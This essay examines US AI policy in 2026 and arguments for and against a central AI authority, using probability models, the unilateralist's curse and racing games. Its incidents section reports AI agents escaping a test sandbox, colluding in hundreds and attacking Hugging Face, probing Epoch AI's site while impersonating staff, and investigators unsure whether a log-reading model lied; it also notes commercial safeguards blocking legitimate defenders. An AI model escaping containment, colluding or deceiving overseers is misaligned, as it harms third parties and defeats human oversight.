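In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos because of its cybersecurity risks. *Free to Build*, a newsletter article on the policy changes of that June, reports that the administration gave up its hands-off approach partly because Mythos could find and exploit security flaws. On 4 May The New York Times reported that officials were discussing a formal government review of new models before release. Some wanted the National Security Agency (NSA), the White House cyber office and the director of national intelligence to run it. The review would not necessarily have allowed the government to block a model that did badly.

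Masnick thought this was worse than the system Trump had scrapped, because it would replace a light check by technical experts with early access for intelligence agencies, which might also gain some power to reject models. Hatheway complained that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight, and that a group designed with the companies it would review would lack independence. These criticisms are compatible, because an intelligence agency could be too secretive to trust with the job and also have too little authority to do it.

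Later that month, the administration shelved a draft of the order, which reportedly included a 90-day review before release. *Free to Build* attributes the decision to lobbying by Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

Trump signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop classified tests of how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

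Developers may offer the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". They can also work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days end when the partners get access, so the government could have the model for longer than that before its public release. If a developer gave a group of banks early access on 1 September and released the model to everyone on 1 October, the government could have it from 2 August, 60 days before the public.

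The order also covers less than the 2023 one in other ways. Its tests measure only cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not meet the definition. A developer can refuse access without breaking any rule, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The order also moved the centre of expertise. It mentions NIST only as a body that the Commerce Secretary acts through when the lead agencies consult him, and it doesn't mention CAISI. NIST still kept working on evaluation, and in July it unveiled the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

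The June order also included cybersecurity measures that had little to do with restoring the old system. It created a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate how they find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. It also told officials to help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Buterin would probably support these measures, although he might not want the NSA involved.

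### A new name and a voluntary accord

On 29 September, after a White House lunch for nearly two dozen technology leaders, Trump signed an order that told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The order's full text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same legal meaning as the old one for now, and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress to adopt. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* concludes that the order changes the government's vocabulary but not the scope of existing law. The order created no testing body and put no duty on developers.

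In the accord they signed that day, SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic also promised to build internal controls that monitor what their models can do and to set up teams to run them. They promised to work with independent outside auditors and to have an independent committee supervise the internal teams, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding. Vice President JD Vance presented it as an example of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The White House was nevertheless considering whether to give the commitments legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super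 Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the first deadlines, which came out of a meeting between officials and the companies on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company should have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor model safety, and should announce how it will check that its models don't "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

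These commitments are specific enough that a company that had hired no auditor by January would be easy to embarrass, but it would be harder to find out whether the controls worked. As of early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, according to the Associated Press.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the director of the federal personnel office.

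The White House did not publish details of the Force's powers at first, but The Wall Street Journal and Politico obtained its charter. The Force is to recommend how government and industry should prepare for threats in areas such as finance, energy, transport and agriculture, and especially biosecurity and the water supply. UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US* reports that the Force may consider whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards, and whether to create automated alerts. A legal requirement would go beyond the voluntary arrangements of June and September, but for now it is only a subject for study.

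The Force has 120 days to report on AI risks, civil liberties, cybersecurity, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. Counting from Trump's announcement, the report is due in February 2027 at the earliest. N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, citing Politico, reports that the Force itself also expires after 120 days unless Wiles extends it or moves its functions to another agency. So the most senior AI body in the federal government could be gone before Congress acts on its advice.

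Hindustan Times reports that Clayton expects governance to develop through dialogue, with the risk-management methods of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission as models. The comparison is a little awkward, since both bodies have legal powers and the Force's job is to coordinate and recommend. Trahan complained that the Force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. Josh Gottheimer, another Democratic representative, questioned whether it would produce real protections or just publicity.

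The Justice Department has since created its own task force, described in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. It coordinates criminal and civil cases that involve AI, serves as the department's main contact with Clayton's group, and can ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an investigation or bring charges. It also takes over the work of an earlier task force, announced in January 2026, which was apparently the one that Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws called for. Its priorities are stopping foreign states, criminals and fraudsters from misusing AI and protecting American technology, and it leaves checking the safety of developers' models to others.

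That job still belongs mostly to CAISSI, but the centre stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political pressure could alter or mute its findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money.

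Some of its work is still visible through partners. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISSI. The questions cover knowledge that could be used for good or harm, and the test is meant to measure how much a model helps a novice and where its safeguards are lacking. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best reached 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. The government learned this through a partnership with a private company, which announced the results itself.

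### The functions before and after

| Function | Under the 2023 order | After the revocation | In December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinating policy | A presidential order with tasks for many agencies | A White House AI adviser, until March 2026 | The Super Intelligence Force, for 120 days unless Wiles extends it |
| Testing models | AI Safety Institute, by agreement with two developers | The same institute, renamed CAISI | CAISSI, by agreement with five developers; classified cyber tests under the June order |
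| Reports from developers | Mandatory for the largest training runs | No duty | No duty; the Force may study one for security breaches |
| Publishing test results | Yes, sometimes after the model's release | Continued for a time | Stopped, apart from work that partners publish |
| Outside audits | Not required | Not required | Promised by six companies, with auditors due by 31 December |
| Blocking a release | No power | No power | No power; the June order authorises no licensing |
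| Prosecuting misuse | General law | General law | General law, with a Justice Department task force to coordinate cases |

### Did the government need these functions after all?

Masnick thinks these events follow a pattern in Trump's second term, in which officials dismantle something, discover that it was "structurally necessary" and rebuild it badly. If he is right, this is a serious argument against abolishing national AI bodies, because even a hostile administration could not do without them.

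But the administration never shut down the testing, so its survival tells us little about how the government would manage without it. Compulsory reporting is the only thing the revocation clearly ended, and almost two years later the government has not brought it back. The interest in breach reports expressed in the charter suggests that some officials feel they are missing information, but breaches are a different subject from training runs. Compulsory reporting may still be valuable, but it is hard to call it indispensable unless its absence did serious harm, and nobody has shown that a particular incident would have gone better under the 2023 order.

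The dangers also changed. Mythos was a 2026 model, and so were the AI agents whose escapes from their makers' control alarmed the public that autumn. Somebody could consistently have opposed federal review in January 2025 and supported it in June 2026. Verdon's view that AI policy was premature is compatible with such a change of mind. If so, the June order responded to new evidence, and the revocation need not have been a mistake at the time.

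The more cynical explanation is that officials rebuilt the system because voters were unhappy. In a Quinnipiac University poll reported around the time of the September order, 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI. Hindustan Times describes the change of name as an attempt to improve the technology's image. The timing fits this explanation, because midterm elections were five weeks away. The content also fits, because a new name and a voluntary accord required very little of the government. If officials had thought testing was essential, the obvious step would have been to give the testing centre a permanent director and more money, but they did neither.

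This explanation fits the June order much less well. Few voters will hear about a classified cyber test or a clearinghouse for software patches, so these are poor ways to win an election. Politics also held the rebuilding back, if lobbying really did stop the 90-day review. The June measures seem to respond mostly to a real security problem and the September ones mostly to public anxiety, though the two motives overlap because the public was anxious partly about real incidents.

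The companies also had reasons to support early federal testing. It gives them expert advice and one main contact in Washington, and the testers can't stop a release. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. These benefits may explain better than either of the other accounts why voluntary testing continued after the order ended while compulsory reporting did not.

One country's experience can't settle whether AI is safer with a national system, since nobody can observe the same two years with Biden's order still in force. The United States is also unusual because it has most of the leading developers and powerful intelligence agencies that can assess their models, so a government that changes its mind can get help quickly. A smaller country that closed its testing body might find that the companies had no reason to work with it again.

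The American case counts against one of the decentralisers' hopes, that independent centres will take over when a national government steps back. When the reporting duty ended, developers regained control over the information. When the government became interested again, coordination went to a task force that answers to the president and his chief of staff. Some states did try to fill the gap, but the administration set up a task force to challenge their laws in court.

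## The argument that more independent actors mean more catastrophic risk

Some supporters of a central authority think that letting many people build or run powerful AI is dangerous in itself. They argue that some AI systems could cause irreversible harm, that each independent actor with such a system adds another chance of that harm, and that only a central authority can limit the number of actors or make them all follow the same rules.

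An actor may be a company that trains a model, a government that uses one or a person who downloads one. The argument doesn't depend on any of them being malicious or on rivals racing each other, although a race would probably make each of them more careless.

### How small risks add up

Suppose that each actor has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that there are n actors whose risks are independent. Each actor avoids a catastrophe with probability 1 − p, so all of them avoid one with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

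1 − (1 − p)^n

If each actor independently has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, the annual risk is 0.5% with one actor and 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5%, with twenty. Over ten years, the risk is about 5% with one actor and 63% with twenty.

A rule that made every actor twenty times safer would reduce the combined risk almost exactly as much as closing nineteen of the twenty, which brings it back to 0.5%. A merger could also increase the risk, because p may change when n does. A single project with a 10% yearly risk would be more dangerous than all twenty original actors together. The formula therefore supports centralisation only if the central project is not much more dangerous than the actors it replaces.

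### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or a shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided one through luck, and he points out that they can't put a ball back.

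His main example is an alternative history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Real ones require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If anyone could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery, no treaty between governments would have kept cities safe.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition has three features. States can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes. The world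 has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their security is at stake. And people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability, which call for different authorities. If an AI model let almost anyone start a deadly pandemic, governments would have to stop individuals. If military AI gave a decisive advantage to whichever country attacked first, a domestic regulator would be useless and only an agreement between states could help. The third kind resembles climate change, where the damage comes from millions of small actions that each benefit the person who takes them. The fourth is an accident that nobody foresees, and a central authority gives little protection against it because that authority could approve the fatal experiment.

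When individuals can easily cause destruction, having fewer AI companies doesn't reduce the number of people who might cause it. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a technology that made destruction this easy, whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion people, that is more than 8,000. He suggests that halving this group would cut the danger by only about 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a catastrophe would take and one might be enough.

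Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance. Their disagreement is hard to settle from history, because people would see a long run of harmless draws whether the urn held no black balls or a few.

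### The unilateralist's curse

People who mean well can also do harm if any one of them can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several agents who can each launch a project and who all want to launch it only if it would do good overall. None of them knows the project's true value, so each estimates it, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The project is therefore launched whenever the most optimistic agent's estimate is above zero, even if all the others expect it to do harm.

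Suppose the project's true value is −1, so it is harmful, and judges' errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1. A single judge approves the project only if they overestimate its value by more than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. If five judges can each launch it, all five hold back only about 42% of the time (0.84^5), so at least one goes ahead about 58% of the time. With twenty judges, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 97%.

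The bias reverses if every judge has a veto. Each judge underestimates a good project, worth +1, badly enough to reject it about 16% of the time, so at least one of five judges blocks it about 58% of the time. The table compares several ways of deciding under the same assumptions.

| Who decides | Harmful project (−1) goes ahead | Good project (+1) is blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One judge | 16% | 16% |
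| Any one of five can launch | 58% | 0.01% |
| Any one of five can veto | 0.01% | 58% |
| Majority of five | 3% | 3% |
| Average of all five estimates | 1% | 1% |

Appointing one judge removes the bias towards action, but that judge can still make mistakes. A majority vote does far better because three judges must make the same mistake to approve something wrongly. So the gain comes mainly from pooling judgements. A central AI authority would get that gain if it asked several independent teams to assess a model and combined their answers, but would lose most of it if one official could overrule them.

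This also clarifies the earlier example of a country that lets five regional offices each test frontier models. Whether decentralised approval is too lax or too strict depends on how many offices have to agree. If a developer needs approval from only one, it can go to the most optimistic, and a harmful model gets through 58% of the time. If it needs approval from all five, the most pessimistic office decides, and a good model fails 58% of the time.

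The curse has real examples. In 1859 a landowner called Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia. Many other people could have done it, but one person was enough, and rabbits became a severe pest. In the late 1970s the staff of The Progressive, an American magazine, worked out how the hydrogen bomb works and published the mechanism, which all four governments thought to know it had kept secret. An open-weight release is similar in one respect, because people can download the model even if every other developer holds back.

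Actors can reduce the curse without a central authority if each becomes more cautious. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when four agents can act alone, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 1, assuming that projects are worth zero on average and that their values vary as much as the errors in the estimates. For the harmful project, this reduces the chance that somebody acts from about 50% to 9%. The good project still goes ahead about 94% of the time. However, all four have to know roughly how many others there are. They also have to follow the rule, and a company whose investors are waiting for a new model has a strong reason to trust its first estimate instead.

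All these figures assume that the judges make independent errors. If they all read the same flawed safety report, five judges are no better than one, and every rule in the table gives 16%. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one launches the harmful project falls from 58% to about 41%, but the chance that a majority approves it rises from 3% to about 11%. Correlated errors therefore make many separate actors less dangerous, and committees less useful, than the simple model implies.

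Bostrom and colleagues concede that lone dissenters may have done more good than harm in the past. Most people with access to the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War that Daniel Ellsberg leaked, presumably thought they should stay secret. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against the original argument. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people in the past may have deferred too much to authority, in which case the curse would have offset that bias. This gives little excuse to AI companies, which make money by releasing models and don't seem to defer too much. Most historical dissenters also took risks that their societies could have survived if the dissenters had been wrong.

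Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the mathematics but argues that institutions already manage many such cases. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually send it forward despite signs of side effects, because later trials should catch them. Many laboratories can therefore propose drugs as long as every drug passes the same tests. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three descriptions. His drug example suggests requiring every AI system to pass the same tests before release, rather than limiting the number of developers. But such tests wouldn't prevent harm that happens inside a laboratory.

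### The 2026 incidents

Several times in 2026, AI models from the few companies that lead the field caused trouble before release. In the most serious case, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity abilities of its AI agents when they broke out of the test environment and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). An independent investigation found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 of them had joined the attack, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*.

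Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that the agents had altered its public models, and it rebuilt the affected machines. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* adds that agents had been breaking into systems for two months before anyone realised, and had also exposed some of OpenAI's own data to the public internet.

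It is unclear how much OpenAI knew at the time. OpenAI says its security team discovered the unusual activity internally, but ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that sources told Reuters the company had no idea what had happened until after Hugging Face contained the attack. Both accounts could be true if the team noticed the activity without understanding it. In either case, OpenAI's internal controls didn't stop the attack.

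*Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which one of its models had entered another organisation's systems without authorisation. *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) lists further incidents from AI training and testing that year, in which agents accessed the statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and altered another organisation's database.

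These incidents show that having only a few developers is not enough to keep AI under control, but they don't show that having more would be equally safe. Only the leading companies had models this capable, so the incidents would be expected to start there, and nobody knows what would have happened if a hundred companies had been running the same tests. One case does suggest that wider access adds risk. In October, agents probed the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated its staff during an evaluation that involved an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. According to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, the agents did not reach any private data.

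The incidents also don't show that AI can cause irreversible harm, because the affected organisations could repair most of the damage. People who know the cases well disagree about how close the incidents came to something worse. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). She doubted there would be another warning before it was too late. Dan Lahav, who runs the security firm Irregular, put the chance of human extinction by the end of the decade "very close to zero". Neither remark is strong evidence, because Cotra was describing an impression and Lahav's firm had overseen tests in which models broke out.

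Irregular's part in these events is better evidence about whether risks are independent, because four rival developers were in effect one actor for this risk. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Lahav blamed a human error that left safety barriers set up incorrectly, and said his company fixed it within a day.

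The total risk is lower if some of each actor's risk comes from a shared cause. Suppose that each of the twenty actors still has a yearly risk of about 0.5%, but half of it comes from a single fault that would affect all of them at once. The total falls from 9.5% to about 5.1%. Twenty actors are still about ten times as dangerous as one, but closing nineteen of them reduces the risk by less than it would if their risks were fully independent. A central authority could also create a shared fault by requiring every developer to use the same testing contractor.

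The Hugging Face attack also raises a problem with n. One company was responsible for 1,200 agents, and hundreds of them worked together, so the agents were not independent. If the danger comes from each risky test, twenty companies that each run fifty tests a year create as many chances of disaster as a single national project that runs a thousand a year. A merger would help only if the merged project ran fewer tests or ran them more safely.

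Stronger public powers could reduce the danger without reducing the number of companies. OpenAI let three researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigate the attack but, according to The Indian Express, limited them to one week of the agents' activity and six days in its offices. The researchers relied heavily on one of the models involved in the attack to read the records, and were not confident they would have noticed if it had lied. An inspector with a legal right to the records could have taken longer and examined the full two months of activity.

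### Wider access also helps defenders

After Hugging Face found the attack, its staff needed AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it didn't send the stolen credentials outside the company.

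Hugging Face has an interest in open models, since it hosts them, but its account is fairly restrained. The company recommends that defenders keep a capable model ready on their own machines, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted users its models without the usual restrictions. Such a programme could have solved the problem without open weights if Hugging Face had joined before the attack. But somebody has to decide in advance who counts as a defender, and a small hospital is less likely to be admitted than a well-known technology company.

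Naam favours wide access partly because it helps defenders, and he expects defenders to have the advantage in software eventually. He also points out that many current attacks come from people who trick closed commercial models into helping them, so keeping weights private doesn't stop criminals from using a model.

Under the formula, twenty potential attackers who each have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe create a total risk of 9.5%. If wider access increases the number of attackers tenfold, to two hundred, better defence would have to reduce each attacker's chance tenfold, to 0.05%, to keep the total risk the same.

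That may be possible in cybersecurity, where one repair can protect millions of computers. It seems much harder for engineered diseases, because an attacker might need to succeed only once, while vaccines and air filters take years to reach everybody. Buterin wants to close this gap by building defences first. Bostrom recommends something similar, which he calls differential technological development, but doubts that it would be enough if protection against a technology remained much harder to develop than the technology itself.

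### What it would take to stop everyone

If a single attacker could devastate civilisation, an authority that stopped most attackers would not be enough. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" as an example of what stopping all of them might require. Everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that if the system cost $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output.

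Bostrom presents this as an illustration and lists its dangers. Such a system could protect a despotic government from rebellion, and a world government would be a single point of failure that nobody could replace. Still, he argues that waiting for a clear threat may leave too little time to respond, because a surveillance network takes years to build and a dangerous discovery could spread within days. He considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but acknowledges that even this would make oppression more likely.

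The calculation should also include the risk of oppression. Suppose that a central authority reduces the yearly risk of catastrophe from 9.5% to 0.5%, but might itself become a permanent tyranny, which would be about as bad. Centralisation then reduces the total risk only if the chance of tyranny is below about 9% a year. If half of each developer's risk comes from a shared fault, the limit falls to about 4.6%. These limits depend on the invented value of p. If p were much smaller, even a slight chance of tyranny would outweigh the benefit of centralisation.

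Less intrusive controls may be enough for some dangers. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that customers would not need their own machines. AI companies do something similar when they keep their models on their own servers and watch for misuse. This controls a dangerous service without monitoring everyone who might want it, but for AI it stops working once anyone can download an equally capable model.

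People have sometimes agreed on limits without a permanent authority. In 1974 American microbiologists stopped experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. These scientists shared a profession and could meet in one place, which is much less true of the people who develop or use AI.

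A national authority also has no power beyond its borders. As Bostrom and colleagues observe, if everyone obeys their own country's laws, the most optimistic country decides for the world. Suppose that fifteen of the twenty actors are in the United States and that Congress merges them into one project with the same 0.5% risk. Six actors remain, and the yearly risk falls from 9.5% to about 3%, but most of the remaining risk comes from the five actors that Congress doesn't control.

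## The argument from racing and shared costs

Competition may raise a developer's chance of causing a catastrophe, even if that chance is low when the developer works at its own pace. A company that wants to spend another three months on safety may release its model anyway because a rival might not wait. Supporters of a central authority think it could let everyone slow down together. They also argue that one expert body can test every company's models more cheaply than the companies can separately, and that it learns more by seeing them all.

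### Two companies that would both rather wait

Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 100. If both are careful, they split it evenly. If only one rushes, it reaches the market first and takes 80. Each company that rushes has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, which would leave both with nothing. The table gives their average payoffs, with company A's first.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
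| --- | --- | --- |
| **A is careful** | 50 and 50; no disaster | 16 and 64; 20% chance of disaster |
| **A rushes** | 64 and 16; 20% chance of disaster | 32 and 32; 36% chance of disaster |

A does better by rushing whatever B does, getting 64 instead of 50 if B is careful and 32 instead of 16 if B rushes. The same is true for B. So both rush, and each gets 32 instead of the 50 they would have got if both had been careful, while everyone else faces a 36% chance of disaster. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the leading AI companies.

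An authority could change the outcome by punishing haste. In this example, an expected fine of more than 16 would make care the better choice in every case. If the authority caught only half the offenders, the fine would have to exceed 32.

The companies might not need fines if they thought rushing was more dangerous. At a 50% chance of disaster, a company that rushes alone averages 40, which is less than the 50 it would get by being careful. If its rival rushes, though, it averages 12.5 by rushing and only 10 by being careful. Each company would then be careful if it could be sure the other would be too, so a reliable way to check would be enough. This holds whenever the risk is between 37.5% and 60%. Above 60%, being careful is better even when the rival rushes.

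These payoffs leave out the public's losses, so a government could reasonably want to slow down two companies that were both happy to race.

### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is large, differences in capability affect who wins much more than differences in safety do.

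A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, s. If one team cuts its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team wins one time in n, so the cut also raises the chance of disaster by about ε/n. The gain and the added risk balance when s = μ/(en). If that formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With five teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

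If each team knows only its own capability x, the weaker teams take more risk. The formula becomes s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. With five teams and e = 1, a team with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.3.

If every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its lead over the second team limits how careful it can be. If it took any more care than this limit allows, the second team could overtake it by dropping all precautions. The leader therefore chooses a level of care s = lead/e. At e = 1, a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster.

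The table applies the three sets of formulas to μ = 2 and e = 1.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams increases the risk throughout the table, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 10, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

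More knowledge also tends to increase the danger, which weakens the case for having a central body test every model and publish the scores. At these settings, two teams that know nothing take no risks, while two that know everything face a 42% chance of disaster. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build the trust needed for an agreement.

Reducing enmity can work nearly as well as reducing the number of teams. For five fully informed teams, halving enmity cuts the risk from 67% to 45%, while merging the teams into two cuts it to 42%.

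The model is especially favourable to a single project because it assumes that complete safety is always available. In the model, a team without rivals would choose complete safety, and the risk would be zero. In reality, nobody yet knows how to make powerful AI completely safe, and a project with no competitors could still be careless or mistaken.

The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that an AI may need some kinds of safety to be effective in the real world at all. For example, few customers would buy an agent that deletes their files. Competition should therefore push developers to fix the faults that customers notice, and the racing argument applies mainly to faults that customers don't notice.

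### The calls to slow down in 2026

Many people inside the companies describe their situation as a race. The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July with 1,134 signatures, including those of chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories wanted the means to slow down later, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they didn't call for a stop or a pause. Their request makes most sense if the companies would wait once they could check on one another, as in the version of the payoff table with a 50% risk.

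Critics suspected the signatories of wanting rules that would protect their employers from competition, or of exaggerating how powerful their products were. One signatory, O'Callahan (2026), replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that everyone he knew on the list was sincere. He is probably right about the people he knows, but a company's sacrifices are better evidence of its motives than its employees' beliefs are.

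In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public and offered it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. It widened access only in July, after the federal government approved, according to *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026). The simple payoff table doesn't predict this sacrifice. But Anthropic delayed a release without stopping development, and by June it had two other models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in public use. In the racing model, teams compete to build AI, so delaying a release may do little to slow them.

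Washington forced a delay that month by using export controls to make Anthropic withdraw both models for nearly three weeks. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. Officials thought GPT-5.6 had capabilities similar to those that led them to restrict Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026), so they at least tried to treat rivals alike. Stopping only one company would have left it with 16 and its rival with 64, which gives every company a reason to fear being the one that has to wait.

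In his 12 September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI agents acting together might seize the whole internet in six to twelve months, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that he proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it, but neither company could take the other two steps without its rivals.

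AI-related shares fell worldwide the following Monday, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). If investors were reacting to the calls for a slowdown, they expected a slowdown to cost the companies money, which is weak evidence against the theory that the executives were just advertising. President Trump dismissed such calls as "negative forces".

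By November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, was also warning that people could lose control of AI. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted in Common Dreams, noticed that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it. Wang's silence could mean that Meta is in a prisoner's dilemma, where a company can sincerely want everyone to stop and still gain by carrying on, or that Meta doesn't want to stop.

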